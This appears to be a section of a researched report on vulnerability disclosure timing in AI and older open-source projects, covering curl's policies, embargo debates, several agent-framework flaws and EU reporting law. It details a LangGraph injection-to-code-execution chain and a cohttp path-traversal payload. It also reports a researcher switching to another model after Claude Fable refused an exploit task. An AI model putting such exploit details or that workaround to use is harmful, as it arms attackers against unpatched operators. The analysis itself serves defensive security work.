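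Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported flaws. Many reports were recent, so that share should rise. The flaws had received 230 CVE IDs and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had both, so at least 85 per cent had neither. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. As a CNA in the pilot, it could now assign CVE IDs to more of these flaws itself. The dashboard doesn't separate the IDs that Anthropic assigned from the rest.

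The CVE records it lists so far are for software such as Wireshark, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel. None is for a serving library or an agent framework. The findings that Anthropic hasn't yet made public may include flaws in these, so users of vLLM or LangChain can't conclude from the list that no flaws were found in their software.

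## Timing fixes and public notice: AI projects compared with older open-source projects

Suppose the maintainers of `example-server` confirm the help-desk team's report. They must then decide how long to keep the flaw private, when to make the code change that fixes it public, and when to publish an advisory. Until they publish the advisory, scanners have no record to match. Older open-source projects have long-standing practices for these decisions, and some changed theirs in 2026.

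### The usual order of events

Coordinated disclosure normally has four steps:

1. The reporter tells the maintainers privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish the details.
2. The maintainers write and test a fix where outsiders can't see it.
3. If Linux distributions package the software, the maintainers warn them a few days ahead so that they can prepare updates.
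4. On an agreed day, the maintainers release the fixed version and publish the advisory and CVE record.

The embargo is the period in which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it private.

Suppliers tend to use most of the time they get. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to suppliers and gives the suppliers 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team is faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026.

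Advance notice to distributions usually goes through a private mailing list called distros. As of April 2026, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gave the maximum embargo as 14 days, with less than 7 preferred. On this list, a flaw generally counts as public if its fix is already in a public repository, so it won't be kept secret.

Openwall's figures for January to July 2025 cover 44 reports with a median embargo of 7 days. The longest lasted just over 20 days, so the limit is somewhat flexible. According to curl's current disclosure policy, the list accepts embargoes of no more than 7 days, so the rule may have since become stricter.

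People have argued for years about how long an embargo should last. In 2012 Deslauriers, of the company behind Ubuntu, objected in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that a week was too short to prepare and test updates. In a later message, Deslauriers quotes the reply that a shorter embargo gets fixes to users sooner and leaves less time for leaks or for somebody else to find the flaw.

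### curl's changes in 2026

curl is a program and library for transferring data, and its developers have worked on it for almost 30 years. It has a small team and is its own CNA.

The curl project already treated minor flaws differently from serious ones. For flaws of low or medium severity, the developers put the fix in the public repository without mentioning security, then published the advisory with the next release, at most 56 days later. According to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of lead developer Daniel Stenberg, only two of about 80 confirmed flaws over some five years were more severe.

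This practice conflicted with the distros list's rules in 2023. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), Stenberg describes notifying the list of six flaws a week before a release. The list refused an embargo because the fixes were already public. He argued that publishing the fixes had not made the vulnerabilities public. The rules now make an exception for curl's low- and medium-severity flaws.

According to Clubic (2026), curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team. It also moved its reports from the bounty site HackerOne to GitHub, then back a month later. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls the move to GitHub a mistake.

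curl made a bigger change on 26 October. It now asks reporters to submit low and medium flaws as public issues on GitHub and keeps only high and critical ones private. In posts collected with *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that more than 90 per cent of recent submissions turned out to be below high severity and that the maintainers could no longer handle the volume in private. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, and he accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

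Bad reports were no longer the reason by then. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the harder problem was a large number of accurate ones. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
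| Completely wrong | 1 |

An embargo would have protected users from at most five of these, and curl gave a low rating to the only one Anthropic had rated medium. The maintainers have also raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11 per cent confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with earlier rates.

The curl team still handles serious flaws the older way, working on the fix in a private branch and making it public no more than 48 hours before the release. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported CVE-2026-92392, which could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

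Under the October policy, curl can now assign a CVE ID in public as soon as it confirms a minor flaw, but it publishes the CVE record only with the release, perhaps several weeks later. Until then, anyone can read about the flaw on GitHub, but a scanner that relies on published records will miss it.

### Dates for some AI flaws

The table sets several AI cases beside three from older projects. A dash means there is no confirmed date.

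| Flaw | Reported | Public fix | Advisory | CVE record | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlit, CVE-2026-22218 and CVE-2026-22219 | 23 Nov 2025 | 24 Dec 2025 | – | probably 2026 | – |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 | by 7 Oct 2025 | by 20 Nov 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 21 Nov 2025 | – |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | – | Sept 2025 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2025 | – |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | – | 14 Apr 2026, after a development build | 17 Mar 2026 | – | within 20 hours of the advisory |
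| Check Point's eleven flaws | – | – | conference talk, 5 Aug 2026 | two had no CVE ID on 6 Aug | – |
| curl, CVE-2026-92392 | 15 Sept 2026 | with release 8.23.0 | with the release | with the release | – |
| cohttp, OSEC-2026-16 | 11 Aug 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 | – | possible probes, 14 Aug |
| PHP | 24 Aug 2026 | 21 Oct 2026 | 21 Oct 2026 | – | before 21 Oct |

**Chainlit**, a framework for building chatbots, had two flaws. One let a logged-in user read any file the server could read, including one that often holds API keys, and the other let an attacker make the server send requests to private addresses. Based on the dates in The Hacker News, the fixed version, 2.9.4, came out 31 days after the report. The CVE numbers begin with 2026, so the records probably appeared at least a week after the fix, and a scanner would have missed vulnerable servers in the meantime.

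**Flowise**, a visual tool for building agents, ran text from the settings of an MCP connection as JavaScript. The maintainers fixed this flaw in version 3.0.6.

**Langflow**'s dates are the most worrying because its advisory came out four weeks before the ordinary release with the fix. The two usually come out together.

**Check Point**, a security company, presented eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) describes how two of them combine in LangGraph, which saves an agent's state in checkpoints:

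1. An application lets outsiders search the history of checkpoints stored in SQLite.
2. LangGraph puts part of the search directly into a database query (CVE-2025-67644), so an attacker can add an invented row to the results.
3. LangGraph treats the row as a saved checkpoint and deserializes it. The contents can make it call Python functions that the attacker has chosen (CVE-2026-28277).

The fixes are in two packages, `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 and `langgraph` 1.0.10. Upgrading only `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` blocks this route but leaves the second flaw exploitable by anyone who finds another way to plant a checkpoint, so a scanner has to match both packages.

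The two findings without CVE IDs were in Google's and Microsoft's frameworks. Google first disputed the finding, then changed the code and paid a bounty. Microsoft also strengthened its framework and paid a bounty, but issued no CVE ID because the framework wasn't yet generally available when Check Point reported the problem. An operator with an old copy of either framework has no CVE record to match it against.

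The table can't show how quickly AI projects usually fix flaws. Only Chainlit has firm dates for both the report and the fix, and vLLM took at least 44 days from the reservation of its CVE ID to the advisory. Both intervals are well below the Zero Day Initiative's medians and close to Chrome's, so they give no reason to think AI projects are slow. Ruflo's one-day fix was faster still. But these cases became known because they were serious or newsworthy, and neglected reports seldom have public dates.

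Langflow's dates show that an AI project can publish an advisory before most users have a fix, and the Microsoft case shows that a supplier can repair a confirmed flaw without creating a CVE record. These are single cases, so they don't show how common either failure is.

### How a public fix reveals the flaw

A code change shows what the developers thought was wrong. If someone adds a check on a file path, a reader can guess that earlier versions let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder. The reader can then write an attack for servers that still run the old code, even if the change's description doesn't mention security.

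In May 2026, just after a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) explains that Kim followed the kernel's normal procedure by posting a new patch publicly and telling only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Somebody else recognised the patch as a security fix and published the details, which ended the embargo.

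The person who noticed, known as _SiCk, called the flaw "Copy Fail 2", while others knew it as Dirty Frag. According to jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026), people could briefly mistake the two names for separate vulnerabilities. A rushed disclosure can also make matching harder, because nicknames appear before CVE IDs.

Most AI projects develop in public too, so a fix for `example-server` would be visible as soon as its maintainers opened an ordinary pull request. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in a private copy of the repository instead. They then merge it, release it and publish the advisory within a few hours. They lose outside review and some automated testing by working privately, which is one reason curl uses this method only for serious flaws.

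### Madhavapeddy's argument against long embargoes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml language, argued in August 2026 that AI agents have made this problem much worse. In his main example, quoted in Willison (2026), his team shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack. Attackers would previously have needed a few days for such a flaw, he says, so releasing a fix within a week or two was reasonable.

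The flaw was probably one in cohttp, an OCaml web library. OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) explains that the library removed `..` steps from an address before it decoded `%2f` into a slash. It found no separate `..` step to remove in `/static/..%2f..%2f..%2fetc/passwd`, which then decoded to a path outside the permitted folder. The patch became public six days before the release.

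The requests aren't conclusive evidence, because automated programs try encoded paths like this on websites all the time, and some could have arrived in those ten minutes by chance. Ruling this out would require comparing the server's logs from before and after the patch. The team had also made the patch public, so the example is an argument for more secrecy during development.

Madhavapeddy's second claim describes a greater threat to embargoes. He found that his own agents could work out the attack when they knew only roughly what it was about, so he could have used it "well before the public patch was available" (Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). If a rumour is enough, keeping the patch private doesn't help once someone has mentioned the affected feature. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, as an attacker could also do.

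Embargoes also assume that nobody else will find the flaw independently in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. If the rate is constant and AI has made rediscovery *k* times as fast, the chance that it happens within *t* days is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(*kt*/365).

| Speed of rediscovery | 7-day embargo | 90-day deadline |
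|---|---|---|
| as in the older estimate | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 10 times as fast | 1.1% | 13.5% |
| 50 times as fast | 5.5% | 51.5% |

The second and third rows use hypothetical rates, since nobody has measured the new one. They show why the argument is stronger against long deadlines than against short embargoes. Even at 50 times the old rate, a vulnerability would usually stay secret for a week, but it would stay secret for three months only about half the time.

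For some targets the rate is clearly high. On 24 August 2026, the security company Wiz reported two serious PHP flaws it had found with the help of AI models. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports four weeks later and released fixes on 21 October. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. This was almost certainly one of the flaws Wiz had found. The PHP team took 58 days to release the fixes, which met the customary deadline but still left users exposed.

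Jeremy Stanley wrote on Openwall's mailing list in April 2026 that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and so to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Linux kernel maintainers now ask people to treat bugs found with a language model as public.

### The case for keeping embargoes

Stanley became more cautious a day later. His follow-up on Openwall's list includes the counter-argument that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone could find the same flaw with the same model may mean only that someone with enough time and money could find any flaw. He decided to keep advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services while working on secret fixes.

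Publishing a flaw early helps attackers immediately, while most operators can do little until they have a fix. Some can turn off a feature or close a port, but an operator whose business depends on Langflow may not be able to do either. Distributions and companies that ship the software also need time to test their updates.

Records of actual attacks give mixed evidence on how much the timing has changed:

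| Source and measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues, median from CVE record to listing in KEV | 2–5 days a year, 2022–2025 | still within 2–5 days |
| Lbath and colleagues, median from CVE record to first public exploit | 1–2 days, 2020–2025 | 5 days |
| VulnCheck, median from publication to first exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |

VulnCheck's figures come from Clubic, which adds that the delay has shortened further since the summer. Both sets of results can be right, because Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, so their median would hardly reflect a fall from 120 days to 80. They also found no change in the share of these flaws that CISA listed on or before the day of the record, which was 24 to 30 per cent every year.

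Attackers may not be using the new AI tools much yet. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only public information. A maintainer who waits for the attack statistics to change before shortening an embargo would probably act too late.

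The best course for a serious flaw is therefore a private fix under a short embargo. A minor flaw can go straight to a public issue if the project releases often. Either way, the fixed version should come out on the same day as the advisory, without waiting for a CVE ID. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison that GitHub used to assign IDs in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. He therefore puts "CVE-PENDING" in his release notes. A scanner that reads GitHub's advisories can match such a flaw before it has a CVE ID.

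In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes companies' services that pool AI-discovered flaws, develop fixes under embargo, and give the fixes to paying subscribers or approved members before the public. The companies justify this by saying that attackers can quickly turn a published patch into an exploit. But it makes the safety of open-source software depend partly on who can pay. Until the public release, an operator outside the scheme would have neither the fix nor a vulnerability record to match against its software, even though many people already knew about the flaw.

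### AI software, or just young projects?

Several problems in these cases would exist without AI. Check Point's Shahar Tal said most of the eleven flaws belonged to familiar types, such as unsafe deserialization and path traversal. Chainlit's two flaws were also of familiar types. There is no obvious reason a missing path check should take longer to fix in a chatbot framework than in a web library.

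Small teams have similar trouble whatever they build. Like curl, rclone is an older project and is not AI software. It received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood says about three quarters of them contain something worth looking at.

Fix rates also vary greatly with how reports arrive. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of carefully selected reports, but only 5 to 26 per cent of those outsiders sent in bulk. One of the bulk programmes, which tests the Linux kernel, predates language models. If AI projects received more bulk reports than other projects, they would appear slower at fixing them even if their maintainers worked equally well.

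A project's age explains other differences. A young project may not have decided who assigns its CVE IDs or whether it will keep patching old versions. It may also have many users on preview releases. Microsoft refused to issue a CVE ID for software that wasn't generally available, and the policy of curl, an older project unrelated to AI, also excludes unreleased code and experimental features that are off by default. Such exclusions do more harm when people run preview software in real systems, as they often do with new agent frameworks.

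A project that releases every week can deliver a fix quickly and needs only a short embargo. But its users have to keep up, and those who have pinned an old version may find that the fix exists only in a newer series with other changes. The distros list is of little use to most users of agent frameworks, because they install from PyPI or npm and the list admits only operating-system distributions. A company that only ships vLLM in a container image wouldn't qualify.

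Only a few causes of delay seem specific to AI software. Suppliers and researchers may disagree about whether an attack that passes through a model is a vulnerability, which uses up part of the embargo. A complete fix is also harder if the program has to restrict what a model can do without breaking its normal functions, a problem Ma and colleagues saw in AI-written patches. A fix that blocks one prompt injection may also fail against a reworded one.

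Researchers could separate these causes by comparing AI and non-AI projects of similar age, team size and release frequency. The flaws they compare should be equally severe and reported by the same organisation in the same way. Anthropic reports flaws to many kinds of open-source project, so its records might make such a comparison possible.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The practices described so far are voluntary, but European law now sets deadlines for some suppliers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices on the EU market. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the products' security. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

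For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available

The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA through a shared platform. They don't have to be public, so an embargo can continue while the authorities know about the flaw. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

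| Who | Duty to report exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| A company that sells an agent product containing Langflow in the EU | yes |
| A foundation that gives lasting support to an open-source project meant for commercial use | yes, as far as it takes part in development, but without fines |
| A volunteer who publishes `example-server` and earns nothing from it | no |
| The help-desk company, which only runs its assistant internally | no |

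If the company in the first row learns at 9:00 on a Monday that attackers are exploiting Langflow in its product, it must send the early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 9:00 on Thursday. These deadlines apply even if Langflow's maintainers have no fix yet. However severe Chainlit's flaws were, they wouldn't have triggered the duty without evidence of attacks.

The regulation sets the start date, so only an amendment could have postponed it. It is harder to establish whether suppliers began reporting on that day, because the notifications are confidential and a lack of public reports proves nothing. Scanners can't access the notifications either. A report leads to an entry that scanners can match only when ENISA adds the flaw to the EUVD, which it can do with the manufacturer's agreement once the flaw is publicly known and a fix or workaround exists.
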